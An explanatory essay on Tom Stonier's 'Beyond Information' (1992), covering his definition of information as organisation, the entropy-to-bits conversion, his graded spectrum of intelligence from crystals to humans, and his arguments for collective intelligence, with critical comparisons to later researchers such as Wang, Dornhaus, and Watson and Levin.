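# Tom Stonier's theory of intelligence in "Beyond Information" (1992)

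## The book and the idea of information behind it

In *Beyond Information: The Natural History of Intelligence* (1992), the biologist Tom Stonier argued that intelligence is a property of systems that process information, and that it evolved gradually, from matter through organisms and societies to machines. Stonier (1927–1999) was born in Hamburg, fled with his family to New York in 1939 and took a doctorate in biology at Yale in 1955. He became professor of science and society at the University of Bradford in England in 1975, and in 1985 he co-founded a company that made programmable robots for schools.

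Springer published the book in June 1992, in nine chapters and 221 pages. After an introduction and a chapter on the range of things that Stonier counted as intelligent, three chapters follow evolution from the first living things through social animals such as ants, bees and dolphins to human societies. Three more cover the history of machines, how computers compare with brains, and the future of machines, and the last chapter is a short summary. In the preamble Stonier called the arrival of machine intelligence the most important development on the planet since the origin of life, and likened it to the appearance of self-replicating molecules some three billion years ago. He based the comparison on information, which he thought molecules, organisms and computers have in common.

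*Beyond Information* is the second of three books. In the first, *Information and the Internal Structure of the Universe* (1990), Stonier proposed that information is as much a part of the physical world as matter and energy. The second book is about intelligence, and its account depends on the physics in the first. The third, *Information and Meaning* (1997), covers meaning and how a brain comes to understand the information it receives.

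### Information as the capacity to organise

Stonier modelled his definition of information on the physicist's definition of energy. Physicists define energy as the capacity to do work, that is, to move something against a resistance. A stretched spring, a hot boiler and a charged battery are very different objects, but all have this capacity. In the *Introduction* to his third book, Stonier (1997) wrote that information can be defined in the same way, as the capacity to organise a system. *Living Being as Informed Systems* (León, 1996) extends the definition to include the capacity to keep a system organised.

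A system is organised when its parts stand in some order, as atoms do in a crystal but not in a gas. Stonier argued that something must account for this difference, and he called it information. Gil Maza and Marijuán (1996), in *La información, ¿abstracción o realidad?*, used Aristotle's term and called information the efficient cause of a system's organisation, meaning whatever brings the organisation about. If so, anything organised contains information, whether or not it has to do with messages or minds. Information also cannot depend on an observer, because crystals had their order long before anybody studied them. "It does not need to be perceived to exist," Stonier wrote in the chapter *Information Physics* (1990), and he added that it needs no meaning and no intelligence to interpret it.

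Stonier's theory depends on the step from "this system is organised" to "this system contains a thing called information". He presented this step as an axiom. *Information Is Not a Third Fundamental Quantity of the Universe* (Cárdenas-García, Miller and Baluška, 2025), which argues that information arises only within living things, reproduces two axioms from the end of Stonier's 1990 book. The first is that information is a basic property of the universe. The second is that the information in a system depends on the linkages that bind simpler units into more complex ones. Stonier thought that a good deal would follow from these axioms.

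Stonier returned to the comparison with energy in a letter, *Definition of information* (1999), which he posted to a mailing list for information scientists less than six weeks before his death. A correspondent, Jim Logan, had asked why the three books seemed to define information in contradictory ways. Stonier replied that the trouble came from insisting on one definition for everything. He argued that DNA, computers and human speech store, transmit and interpret information in different ways, so one should talk about information systems rather than information alone. He thought the science of information was about where the physics of energy had been at the end of the eighteenth century. Physicists did not understand that one form of energy could turn into another, or write the equations for the change, until the middle of the nineteenth.

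Physicists came to treat heat, motion and electricity as forms of one quantity, energy, because a given amount of one always yields the same amount of another and the total never changes. Stonier's information has no such conservation law, since on his account a system can simply lose it. In *Towards a new theory of information* (1991), he stated that the various forms of information are interconvertible, as forms of energy are. By 1999 he conceded that scientists had little understanding of how one form of information converts into another. He did, however, claim to have a conversion rate between information and energy.

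Gil Maza and Marijuán describe another distinction that Stonier carried over from physics, between structural and kinetic information. Structural information is held in the arrangement of a system, while kinetic (or dynamic) information acts on a system and changes it. Their biological example is the difference between an organism's genotype, the inherited sequence, and its phenotype, the body and behaviour that actively express it. The distinction helps with an ambiguity in defining information as a "capacity to organise". The phrase suggests something that acts on other things, but the information in a crystal is the crystal's own order. Stonier needed both kinds, much as a physicist needs both the potential energy of a raised weight and the kinetic energy of its fall.

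### Entropy, the bit and the figure of 10^23

To put a number on information Stonier used entropy. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius introduced the idea in 1865, to describe how heat spreads out and becomes unavailable for work. A body that takes in heat gains entropy equal to the heat divided by the temperature, which is why the unit is the joule per kelvin. Ludwig Boltzmann later explained the same quantity by counting. The molecules of a gas can occupy an enormous number of arrangements that all look alike from outside. If W is the number of equally likely arrangements, the entropy S is

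S = k ln W

where ln is the natural logarithm and k, Boltzmann's constant, is about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A system with only one possible arrangement has W = 1 and an entropy of zero. More possible arrangements mean more entropy, and in everyday language more disorder.

Erwin Schrödinger, in 1944, wrote a letter D for disorder in place of W. Stonier started from that version, and Gil Maza and Marijuán set out the derivation. If S = k ln D, then D = e^(S/k). Let order be the inverse of disorder, 1/D, and let information be proportional to order. Then

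I = I₀ e^(-S/k)

where I is the information in the system and I₀ is the information it would have at zero entropy. As entropy rises, information falls, and it falls steeply: each doubling of the number of arrangements halves it. Stonier gave the reasoning in words in the chapter *Information and Entropy* (1990): organisation is an ordered arrangement of parts, order is the opposite of disorder, and so the more disordered a system is, the less information it contains. Fulbright (2022), in *On Measuring Cognition and Cognitive Augmentation*, prints the same formula but describes S as Shannon's entropy, the measure of unpredictability in messages that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For the exponent to come out as a plain number, S has to be in the same units as k, so it must be the entropy of thermodynamics.

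The bit comes from the theory of messages. One bit is what it takes to settle a choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as heads or tails. Two bits settle a choice among four and n bits a choice among 2^n. Boltzmann's W is also a number of alternatives, so one can ask how many bits it would take to single out one arrangement from all of them. Set W = 2^n, and Boltzmann's formula becomes S = n k ln 2. Turned round, this is

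n = S / (k ln 2)

An entropy of one joule per kelvin is equivalent to 1 / (1.38 × 10^-23 × 0.693), or about 1.04 × 10^23, bits. This agrees with Stonier's 1991 article, where he wrote that a change of one joule per kelvin equals roughly 10^23 bits.

Melting one gram of ice at 273 kelvin takes about 334 joules. Dividing the heat by the temperature gives an entropy increase of 1.22 joules per kelvin, or about 1.3 × 10^23 bits, which is a little under four bits per water molecule. Stonier would have said that the ice lost that much organisation when its crystal structure broke up. He worked on similar examples in *Information and the Internal Structure of the Universe*, whose contents list includes sections on the information content of a crystal and on the denaturation of trypsin, in which a digestive enzyme loses its folded shape.

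The arithmetic is correct, and physicists today would accept the conversion. In *Temperature as Joules per Bit* (2024), Bédard, Berthelette and colleagues go further and propose that physics should routinely measure entropy in bits. Temperature, measured in joules per bit, would then simply be the energy needed to raise a system's capacity for information by one bit. One of them, Xavier Coiteux-Roy, said in the American Institute of Physics news item *A bit better than a kelvin* (2025) that people would view entropy quite differently if computer science had come before thermodynamics.

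Bédard and colleagues, however, equate entropy with information *capacity*, so a system gains bits as its entropy rises, whereas in Stonier's theory it loses them. Fulbright gives a limit from the physics of computation that also rises with entropy. A system can have at most S/(k ln 2) bits available to process. At zero entropy that limit is zero, while in Stonier's formula information is at its full value, I₀. Both sides use the same conversion factor but disagree about what the bits count. Bédard and colleagues use them to count the alternatives open to a system, while Stonier uses them to count the order it has lost. No calculation with Boltzmann's constant can settle this disagreement, because the constant only changes the units.

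The figure of 10^23 bits per joule per kelvin converts between two units of entropy, as 2.54 converts inches into centimetres, so it does not make information a separate constituent of nature alongside energy. A joule per kelvin is an amount of energy divided by a temperature, and bits can therefore be converted into energy only at a stated temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, one bit corresponds to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, and at 3 kelvin to a hundredth of that. Stonier's phrase that energy and information are "readily interconverted" suggests a firmer relation. In the 1999 letter he also called entropy a ridiculous concept that scientists could replace with talk of lost organisation, yet he could count the lost bits only by converting a measured entropy into bits.

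The theory is supposed to lead to intelligence, but its formula gives only the fraction of I₀ that survives at a given entropy, not I₀ itself. Everything that makes a living cell more interesting than a grain of salt has to be in I₀. León objected that Stonier used "organisation" as though it meant "order", which is very debatable. A salt crystal is highly ordered because it repeats one small pattern, while a cell is less regular and does far more. Gil Maza and Marijuán suggest that nothing prevents a system from becoming still more organised as information is added to it, even past the point of zero entropy, and they accept that this would mean amending the third law of thermodynamics. However, Boltzmann's W counts arrangements and cannot drop below one, so an entropy below zero would need another definition of disorder. Nor does the formula measure intelligence, since a gram of ice changes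 by 10^23 bits when it melts without becoming more or less intelligent.

### Systems that build on earlier systems

Stonier looked for what the bits leave out in the way systems are organised. His second axiom, from 1990, already described linkages that bind simple units into complex ones, and from it he concluded that "the universe is organised into a hierarchy of information levels". This part of the theory draws more on biology than on physics, and it holds without the exponential formula.

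An information-processing system, in Stonier's use, is anything that takes in information and acts on it or changes it. The third chapter of *Information and Meaning* covers human societies, ant colonies, the nervous system, the immune system, the bodily controls that keep fluids in balance, single cells, and mechanical and electronic devices. In the 1999 letter, Stonier gave the principle that orders them, which is that some information systems differ from more primitive ones but cannot exist without them. Gil Maza and Marijuán give the example of complex multicellular organisms, which could not appear until there were simple cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria. A nervous system needs cells, a human society needs people with nervous systems, and a computer, so far, has needed a society to build it.

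The arrangement is a hierarchy because the dependence runs only one way. Bacteria, for example, lived for a very long time without animals. Stonier saw the same accumulation in language and in technology, where later improvements make an invention more efficient. In each case, he thought, added information had made an organised system more organised.

Stonier coined a set of labels for the classes in the 1992 book. The index lists partIPS, gravIPS, genIPS, nervIPS, humIPS and techIPS, all on one page of the closing chapter, in a section on the evolution of information-processing systems. The same page covers subatomic particles, atoms, DNA, ecosystems and the human body, so the scheme starts with nonliving matter. The classification was unfinished, and seven years later he still wrote that the field badly needed a taxonomy of information and information systems.

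A hierarchy of this sort ranks systems by what they presuppose, not by intelligence. An ecosystem presupposes organisms, but it is not necessarily more intelligent than they are. To rank systems by intelligence, Stonier needed a separate account of what a system does with its information. The book's title refers to this step, and the last part of the opening chapter is headed "Beyond Information: The Evolution of Intelligence". In his view, information has existed since the beginning of the universe. Systems arose that could process it, later systems built on those, and the processing evolved into intelligence, which for Stonier comes in degrees and does not require a brain.

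## How the book defines and grades intelligence

Stonier defined intelligence in the opening chapter, under the heading "Intelligence: The Basic Definition". The index lists "survivability" and "reproducibility" for those pages, and lists both again, with "goal orientation", for the first page of the next chapter. These entries suggest that he defined a system as intelligent roughly to the extent that it uses information in ways that help it survive, reproduce or reach a goal. This is a paraphrase, not Stonier's wording.

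### Survival, reproduction and goals

Survivability is a system's ability to go on existing when conditions change. Sweating and shivering, for example, let people survive a wider range of temperatures. Stonier's definition of intelligence covers only information-processing systems, so durability alone does not make something intelligent. A granite boulder outlasts every organism, but it does not qualify because it neither takes in information about its surroundings nor responds to them.

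Reproducibility is the ability to give rise to copies. A biologist would group it with survival, though the two can conflict. A Pacific salmon, for example, spawns once and dies. Anna Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, points out that evolution favours whatever increases individual reproduction, whether or not it helps survival.

A system is goal-oriented if it acts to bring about a particular state and corrects itself when it falls short. This criterion covers activities with no obvious bearing on survival, such as chess, and does not require a conscious purpose. Dornhaus notes that biologists generally use the word "intention" for goal-seeking that has evolved, and that they expect to find it in any organism.

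All three criteria concern what a system achieves, and none mentions a brain. They also differ from IQ, which the book's index lists on the first page of the definition. Richardson (2022), in *Understanding Intelligence*, explains that psychologists choose the short questions and puzzles in IQ tests because scores on them correlate with educational and social outcomes, and objects that the choice has little other theory behind it. Such a score ranks people against other people, so it has no meaning for a plant. The AI researcher Pei Wang argues in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that IQ works tolerably well for humans because they start life with similar abilities, so what they can do at a certain age is a fair guide to how well they learn. The same inference fails for a computer, because its makers can build in as much ability as they like.

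Later researchers have also tried to define intelligence without reference to brains. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, proposes using information to measure how brains, swarms and computers are organised, and comparing them on that basis rather than by what they are made of. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, quote a definition of cognition by Lyon that is similar to Stonier's definition of intelligence. Lyon defines cognition as the mechanisms by which an organism gets to know its environment, values parts of it and deals with it productively, in order to survive, grow and reproduce. Both definitions include survival and reproduction. However, Lyon's covers only organisms, which excludes all machines, and it requires some familiarity with the environment as well as a useful response to it.

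Stonier closed the second chapter with a section on intelligence and the control of the environment. The section's index entries include adaptation and homeostasis, a body's process of keeping its internal conditions steady. Control plausibly links information to survival. For example, an animal that digs a burrow and stores food changes its surroundings in its own favour, so it depends less on a mild winter.

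### From people down to crystals

Stonier called his ordering a spectrum. According to the book's index, the passage that introduces the idea mentions colour and the name Munsell. Albert Munsell was an American painter who devised a system for classifying colours in the early twentieth century. Colour is a good model for a property that comes in degrees, because red passes gradually into orange, yet a tomato and a carrot clearly differ in colour.

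The second chapter starts with human intelligence and works downwards. The index entries for the human section include IQ, collective memory and the world model, an internal picture of one's surroundings that lets one think through an action before taking it. Other animals come next, under the heading "Sub-human Intelligence". The entries for that section include anticipation, sign language, toolmaking and Jane Goodall, who saw wild chimpanzees make tools. A separate section covers self-consciousness in animals, and a short one covers dolphins.

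Evidence since 1992 mostly supports a gradual ordering at this end. Dornhaus writes that scientists have repeatedly tried and failed to find one mental skill that separates humans from all other animals. The candidates included tool use, memory of particular events, and metacognition (knowing what one knows). Researchers have since reported several such skills even in arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. Dornhaus concludes that intelligence is not something a species simply has or lacks.

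Stonier put instinct, behaviour that an animal does not have to learn, below dolphins. The index entries around this point include Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a signal, and three kinds of computer memory. The maker of a ROM chip fixes its contents at the factory, a user can write to a PROM chip once, and a computer rewrites its RAM constantly. The three would correspond neatly to inborn behaviour, behaviour that early experience fixes for life, and behaviour that stays open to learning.

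Two headings then cover whether intelligent behaviour needs a brain, and whether it needs a nervous system at all. The index lists an example for the first question, *Aplysia*, a sea slug that has clusters of nerve cells instead of a centralised brain but can learn to ignore a harmless touch. For the second, it lists two plants, the Venus flytrap and the touch-me-not (*Mimosa pudica*), and files the discussion under "plant intelligence". Plants have no nerves but do have electrical signals. Interalia Magazine's *Can plants think?* describes how two electrical pulses in quick succession shut the trap on an insect, and three more tighten it to crush and digest the prey. The trap therefore responds to the number of pulses, so a single accidental touch does not set it off.

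Parts of organisms come after plants. One of Stonier's examples seems to have been vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water when the blood becomes too concentrated. This system senses a condition and corrects it, usually without the organism noticing. Stonier calls the forerunners of intelligence "proto-intelligence" and places them at the bottom. The index entries for this section include crystals, DNA, RNA, feedback, memory and cyclic behaviour.

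Stonier kept nearly the same order in *Information and Meaning* five years later, though he gave proto-intelligence its own chapter and moved micro-organisms into the main spectrum. The order is based on what each system lacks, starting with human language and culture, then learning, a brain, nerves, and finally life. It does not follow from the three criteria. Some bacteria can divide every twenty minutes, and bacteria have survived for billions of years, so a ranking by survival and reproduction would put them well above people, who come first in Stonier's chapter. The criteria may help determine whether a system belongs on the spectrum, but its position must depend on something else.

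Control of the environment is the measure most likely to separate humans from other organisms, since humans have so much of it, but the separation is less clean than one might expect. Dornhaus notes that social insects regulate the temperature of their nests and that some microbes may help clouds to form. Photosynthetic bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen and caused a mass extinction. Stonier could answer that these bacteria changed the planet without controlling it, because they did not adjust their output to reach any particular atmosphere. That answer is fair, but it makes the grade depend on how a system uses information, which Stonier would need another measure to assess.

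### Where proto-intelligence ends

The book's headings and index do not mark the point at which proto-intelligence becomes intelligence. In the closing chapter's overview, one page covers proto-intelligence, clay, crystals and viruses, and the next covers micro-organisms, adaptation, trial and error, learning and environmental control. If the topics follow the order of the argument, the change comes at about the level of the living cell.

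Stonier was more explicit about machines in a 1997 chapter, *Machine and Electronic Intelligence*, which set out to examine the transition from systems that are unintelligent, or show "mere proto-intelligence", to those that "might be considered intelligent". This wording allows for information-processing systems with no intelligence, so the spectrum does not include everything that handles information. The chapter's next heading is "Can a House Learn?", which suggests that Stonier regarded learning as at least part of the difference. But the 1992 book's index also lists its section on proto-intelligence under learning, so he probably did not use learning as a simple dividing line.

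### A thermostat, a plant, a bee and a computer virus

The table below applies the criteria to four of Stonier's own cases. The last column gives each case's place in the 1992 book, and the judgments in the other columns are this report's, not Stonier's.

| System | Helps itself survive? | Reproduces? | Has a goal? | Place in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes, one that people set | Indexed alongside proto-intelligence |
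| Touch-me-not | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the biologist's sense | "Plant intelligence" |
| Honeybee worker | Yes | Only through the colony | Yes | Animal and collective intelligence |
| Computer virus | Yes | Yes, with a host computer | Only its programmer's | "True Artificial Intelligence" |

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. When the room warms up, the strip straightens and switches the heating off. This is negative feedback, in which the result of an action acts back on its cause and limits it. The thermostat processes information and keeps to a goal, but it does nothing to preserve itself and cannot reproduce. People also set its goal. Hossaini, of the engineering department at King's College London, contrasts living things, which use energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, with present-day autonomous machines,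 which pursue only the goals that people assign to them. Proto-intelligence seems the right label for a device that meets only one criterion and needs people's help to meet it.

The touch-me-not folds its leaves when something touches them, which probably makes them less inviting to eat. A closed leaf catches less light, so a plant that folded at every raindrop would do badly. The Common Reader's *Plants Warn, Defend, Scream, Remember, and Plan Ahead* reports that the plant stops folding after repeated harmless touches. When researchers repeatedly dropped the plants, the leaves closed immediately at first but later stayed open, even when the researchers dropped the plants again a month later. The plant meets all three criteria with a response that changes with experience.

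Honeybees have brains and learn. Dornhaus describes how an inexperienced bee may need quite a while to find out what a flower is and how to get food from each kind. But the criterion of reproduction is hard to apply to them, because workers rarely have offspring of their own and spend their lives raising the queen's. A single worker does poorly on it, even though honeybees are among the cleverest insects known, while the colony, which Stonier also treated as intelligent, does well. Anyone who uses the criteria therefore has to decide first what counts as the system.

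A computer virus is a program that inserts copies of itself into other programs or files. Many viruses also hide from antivirus software. The index lists survivability and reproducibility, but not goal orientation, for the start of the passage headed "True Artificial Intelligence", so Stonier probably did not require a system to meet all three criteria. The heading makes sense on these terms, since a chess computer of 1992 could beat most people at chess but could not copy itself or resist being switched off, while a virus of a few hundred instructions could spread through thousands of machines against their owners' wishes. Many readers would take this as a reason to doubt the criteria, because the virus carries out the same instructions every time and its author did all the thinking.

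### Fixed and learned behaviour

That doubt becomes a general objection under Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which divides information systems into instinctive and intelligent ones. An instinctive system, like a mathematical function, always gives the same solution to the same problem. An intelligent system's solutions change as it gains experience. Wang defines intelligence as a form of adaptation, driven by experience, by which a system pursues its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that already knew everything relevant to its goals would not need to adapt. "Insufficient" means that the system's resources are finite, it must work in real time, and it may meet something new at any moment.

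By Wang's test, the thermostat and the ordinary computer virus are instinctive, and the honeybee is intelligent. The touch-me-not is also intelligent, if the dropping experiments are a guide. This division doesn't match Stonier's ordering, because it counts a plant without nerves as intelligent but not the program that Stonier called truly intelligent. Wang classes most animals as instinctive, which is hard to reconcile with the learning that biologists have since found in insects.

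Stonier's and Wang's theories differ most over success. Stonier judges a system's intelligence by what it achieves, while Wang looks at how its abilities change, so a highly capable system may have no intelligence in Wang's sense. Two kinds of bee described by Dornhaus make a good test case. Some solitary bees of the American Southwest feed on a single species of cactus. They inherit knowledge of what its flowers look like and how to handle them, and they waste no time on anything else. Bumblebees can learn to feed from any type of flower, and even from tunnels and mazes that scientists build, but they make mistakes while they learn. In a habitat that never changes, the cactus bee does better. It would then be at least as intelligent as the bumblebee by Stonier's criteria, but plainly less intelligent by Wang's definition.

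Wang and Dornhaus agree that learning is not always worth having. Wang notes that adaptive systems do no better than others where changes follow no pattern. According to Dornhaus, learning evolves in nature where the best behaviour changes over the generations but an animal can still predict it from what it senses. Where the cues are too unreliable, choosing at random works better.

Stonier's best reply is that a spectrum needs no sharp boundary. In the notes *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang agrees that intelligence is a matter of degree but insists that it still needs a boundary, and that drawing it too widely is as bad as drawing it too narrowly. Wang argues that AI research has no aim without one. That reason matters less for Stonier, who was writing a natural history and could discuss borderline cases without deciding whether they count as intelligent.

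The reply works against the complaint that Stonier's boundary is vague, but less well against the complaint that he included the wrong things. Even without a sharp line between red and orange, green is not a shade of red. The ability to learn can also be entirely absent. An ordinary thermostat, for example, responds in its twentieth year exactly as it did on its first day. Stonier can deal with the thermostat by calling it proto-intelligent, but he gave a much higher label to the virus, which by the same measure does not learn either.

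Stonier could have made a better case for counting instinct as intelligence. One heading in *Information and Meaning* is "DNA as Memory", and the idea applies to the cactus bee. The individual bee does not learn what a cactus flower looks like, but over many generations the bees that recognised the flowers left more offspring. If the lineage counts as the system, the inborn behaviour is a record of past experience, and the system adapts. This brings most instinctive animals back into the spectrum of intelligence. The argument does not apply to the typical computer virus of the period, because its copies were identical and improvements came from programmers.

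### One scale or several

Dornhaus's evidence supports Stonier's view that intelligence comes in degrees, but it also suggests that there may be no single thing for the degrees to measure. Citing work by Gingins and Bshary, Dornhaus reports that having one mental ability does not reliably predict that a species will have others. The reed warbler, a small bird in whose nest cuckoos lay their eggs, can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own by extremely subtle differences. Yet when a cuckoo chick hatches, the warbler feeds it, although it looks nothing like a warbler chick. This is probably because warblers reject eggs so well that few ever face a cuckoo chick, so natural selection has had little chance to improve their recognition of it. Abilities vary even among fish of the same kind. Sticklebacks that live near lake bottoms are good at learning landmarks, while those in open water, where there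 are no reliable landmarks, are not.

Abilities do not rise and fall together, so one number cannot summarise them. A ranking has to give each ability a weight, and different weights can reverse the order. A warbler, for example, would be better than most animals at judging eggs but worse than many at recognising chicks. One system can still safely be called more intelligent than another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it leaves many pairs unranked.

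Wang accepts much the same limit. Of two systems that are otherwise equal, the more intelligent is the one that adapts faster, accepts more kinds of information or uses its resources more efficiently. Wang then scores a system's degree of intelligence as the fraction of comparable systems that it surpasses, so a system that surpasses three out of four gets 0.75. Wang acknowledges that the method works only among comparable systems, so a bee and a chess program, for example, would have no common score.

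Stonier knew that abilities could be uneven. In *Thinking about thinking machines* (1984), he granted that many operations of computers "reflect only some single capacity", but pointed out that computers already far exceeded human ability in mathematics. He expected engineers to eventually extend computers to all the other mental faculties. If they did, machines would surpass humans in every faculty, and comparing the two would no longer require weighting different abilities. The problem of weights would remain for the rest of the spectrum, because organisms such as bees and touch-me-nots will not acquire the abilities they lack.

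The reference to Munsell suggests a better solution. Munsell's system places each colour by three separate measures (hue, lightness and strength) rather than along a single line. Stonier could have described intelligence in the same way, with separate measures for learning, memory, control of the environment and so on. This would have suited the view of information in his 1999 letter, where he rejected the demand for a single definition and asked for a taxonomy of systems. It would also answer Dornhaus, since the warbler would score high on one measure and low on another. However, "more intelligent" would then have no general meaning, and Stonier used it as though it had one, both in ordering the second chapter and in a later heading, "Why Computers will Become Smarter than People".

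## The evidence from organisms, societies and machines

The fourth and fifth chapters of *Beyond Information* are mainly about groups, such as ant colonies, laboratories and whole civilisations. Stonier thought that a group could have an intelligence of its own, which he called collective intelligence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Collective Intelligence*, a group has this kind of intelligence only if its members gather information at least partly independently, process it by interacting, and together solve a cognitive problem in a way that no isolated member could. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, add that the intelligence must come from the relationships between the members, not from their own cleverness.

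### Clay, microbes and animal groups

Stonier's third chapter covers the origin of life and includes about six pages on clay. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. A clay crystal grows in layers, and a new layer may repeat the irregularities of the layer below. When the crystal breaks, each piece keeps the pattern and continues to grow. Patterns that helped a clay to grow or stay in place would become more common, and organic molecules could later have taken over the copying.

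The clay hypothesis would suit Stonier's theory, because it describes a step between a crystal, which only has order, and a cell, which uses information. But nobody has shown that natural clays copy complicated patterns accurately enough for selection to improve them, and many biologists prefer RNA as the first replicator. Stonier seems to have had doubts too, since a section of his 1997 book is headed "Is the Clay Hypothesis Enough?".

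The same chapter ends with micro-organisms that act together, and the index lists amoebae and bacteria there. A well-studied example is the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which lives as single cells while it has bacteria to eat. A starving cell releases pulses of a chemical. Its neighbours crawl towards the source and release pulses of their own, until many thousands of cells gather into a slug. The slug crawls towards light and turns into a stalk topped with spores, and the cells that form the stalk die. The cells interact, and none could build a stalk alone, but whether they solve a cognitive problem depends on how broadly one uses the word "cognitive". *Collective intelligence in social animals* uses it broadly enough to include bacterial communities, along with insect colonies, fish schools and bird flocks.

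Honeybees, which have their own section in the fourth chapter, are a stronger case. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect hollow trees and return to dance. The angle and length of the dance indicate where the tree is, and scouts repeat the dance more often for better sites. Other scouts follow the directions, inspect the site themselves and dance in turn. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, the swarm flies there. It usually picks the best site available, although few of the scouts have seen more than one. The colony therefore makes a comparison that no single bee makes, which is what both definitions of collective intelligence require. Collecting more nectar with a thousand foragers than with one does not meet this requirement, because the foragers are only doing more of the same work.

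Dolphins are harder to assess because each animal is so capable. A group can drive fish into a tight ball and take turns feeding on them, which one dolphin could not do. But an observer cannot easily tell how much of the plan each dolphin understands, and so how much of the intelligence belongs to the group. Stonier's chapter has a section on the difference between social and collective intelligence. Social intelligence usually means an individual's skill in dealing with others, which dolphins plainly have.

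The chapter also covers animal culture, meaning behaviour that animals learn from one another. In one laboratory study, squirrels that had watched an experienced squirrel eat hickory nuts learned to eat them in half the time that other squirrels needed. Such learning lets a group keep a discovery after the discoverer has died, and the discovery can spread much faster than a genetic change. This shows that a group can store information outside its genes, but it does not show that the group thinks.

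### Collective intelligence inside the body

Stonier placed some parts of organisms on his spectrum of intelligence, and biologists have since taken this idea much further. Watson and Levin argue that every organism is itself a collective, whose parts descend from things that once lived separately. Chromosomes arose from free-living molecules that copied themselves, complex cells from bacteria that joined together, and animals from single cells. A brain is also a collective, made of neurons that are individually unintelligent, and it learns when the connections between them change.

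Watson and Levin argue that some tissues have intelligence as the psychologist William James defined it in 1890, the ability to reach the same goal in different ways. Their evidence includes the kidney tubule of the newt. Normally about eight cells communicate to form a tube of the right diameter. When experimenters make the cells larger, fewer of them form a tube of the same diameter, and a single very large cell can do it by bending around itself. In another experiment, tadpoles developed normal faces although their facial organs had started out in the wrong places.

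Watson and Levin also propose a mechanism, whereas none appears in Stonier's headings or index. A network can compute if its units respond to signals from other units and some signals affect them more than others. Genes that switch one another on and off form such a network, as do neurons and, in principle, the members of a society. Watson and Levin call their framework speculative. A sceptic could say that the newt's cells evolved by natural selection to correct errors as an elaborate thermostat would, without understanding anything.

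The sceptic's point is stronger against the broadest version of the idea, stated in the title of Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues' paper, *All intelligence is collective intelligence*. If every intelligent thing is a collective, the word "collective" no longer distinguishes a bee colony from a bee. Chis-Ciure and Levin suggest a more testable approach, measuring how efficiently a living system searches among possible solutions to one kind of problem at a time. Biologists could then compare a tissue with an animal, but they would get a separate score for each kind of problem rather than a single ranking.

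### The X-ray and the W boson

In *Information Technology, Collective Intelligence and the Evolution of Human Societies*, Stonier (1992) began his discussion of human groups by contrasting two discoveries in physics. Conrad Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895, working alone, and was the sole author of the first paper. In the 1980s, researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, discovered the W boson, a particle involved in radioactive decay. Their paper had 135 authors from twelve European and two North American institutions. Many hundreds of people at CERN had contributed, and thousands more elsewhere had given scientific, political and financial support. Stonier considered this contrast one of the best demonstrations that humans have collective intelligence.

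The second discovery took more people, but a large task can need many people without making the group intelligent. In Adam Smith's pin factory, one worker draws the wire, another cuts it and a third sharpens the point. Together they make far more pins than they could separately, but the factory solves no problem that one pin-maker could not solve alone. Counting authors also exaggerates the difference between the two discoveries. Roentgen relied on vacuum tubes, electrical coils and photographic plates that other people had invented, but he did not list those inventors as authors, whereas particle physicists usually list the people who built the detector.

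Stonier could have made a better argument from how the physicists found the particle. A W boson decays almost instantly, sometimes into an electron and a neutrino. The neutrino escapes undetected, so the physicists had to infer it from missing momentum. The sideways momentum of everything that leaves a collision should add up to zero, and if the measured total does not, something undetected has carried away the rest. No single part of the detector can measure this total, so the physicists had to combine measurements from the whole apparatus. Several institutions had built it, and each group had to rely on the others' work.

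That fits the definition of collective intelligence fairly well, although one physicist could do the final calculation once the data were collected. The W boson paper therefore probably reflects some collective intelligence and a great deal of division of labour, but the number of authors doesn't show how much of each. Measuring that would require giving the same problems to groups of equally able people who communicate in different ways. The two discoveries also involved different kinds of problem, since Roentgen came across something unexpected, while the CERN team was looking for a particle that theorists had predicted.

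### China, Europe and the printing press

Stonier's case study of China and Europe is a little closer to such an experiment. China led Europe in many technologies for centuries before Europe overtook it. Human brains hardly changed in that time, so they can't explain the reversal. A plausible part of the explanation is how people shared and used knowledge. The index entries for the case study include canals, the Silk Route, Gutenberg, the Royal Society, trade policy, mass literacy, and the difference between phonetic and pictographic writing. These show which factors Stonier considered, but not how much weight he gave each.

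Printing is the obvious candidate, but the Chinese were printing from woodblocks long before Gutenberg. The historian Tim Barrett, interviewed in Podularity's *A Chinese character*, wondered why printing does not seem to have transformed intellectual life in China as it did in Europe. It arrived in China with "no great fanfare", and people said little about it for a long time.

The writing system might explain the difference, because a printer needs only a few dozen kinds of type for an alphabet but thousands for Chinese characters. Korea is a good test. *Information Flows and Intellectual Ferments* recounts that Korea had movable metal type and introduced a short alphabet in the fifteenth century. A small flurry of publishing followed, but no revolution in reading. Few Koreans could read, and some of the elite preferred Chinese characters. That an alphabet and a press were not enough counts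 against histories that explain such changes by technology alone, but it agrees with Watson and Levin's view that a group's intelligence depends on how its members are connected.

Comparing two civilisations cannot isolate one cause, because China and Europe also differed in government, geography and war. The argument would also be circular if Europe's success were both the evidence for its greater collective intelligence and the result that this intelligence is supposed to explain.

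The rest of Stonier's chapter moves from speech to writing, printing and electronic communication. Speech reaches only people within earshot and does not last. Writing lasts, printing makes copies cheap, and electronic networks deliver them almost at once. *Origins of human stigmergic problem solving* connects this sequence with the behaviour of insects. Stigmergy is cooperation through traces left in the surroundings, as when an ant follows a scent trail other ants have laid. A written solution works in a similar way, because people who never met its author can find and reuse it. According to the same work, most researchers agree that writing and printing greatly improved what people can do collectively.

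These inventions had to come in this order because printing requires writing and writing requires language. Each step made a society better connected but not necessarily wiser, since a faster network also spreads mistakes faster.

### From calculators to neural networks

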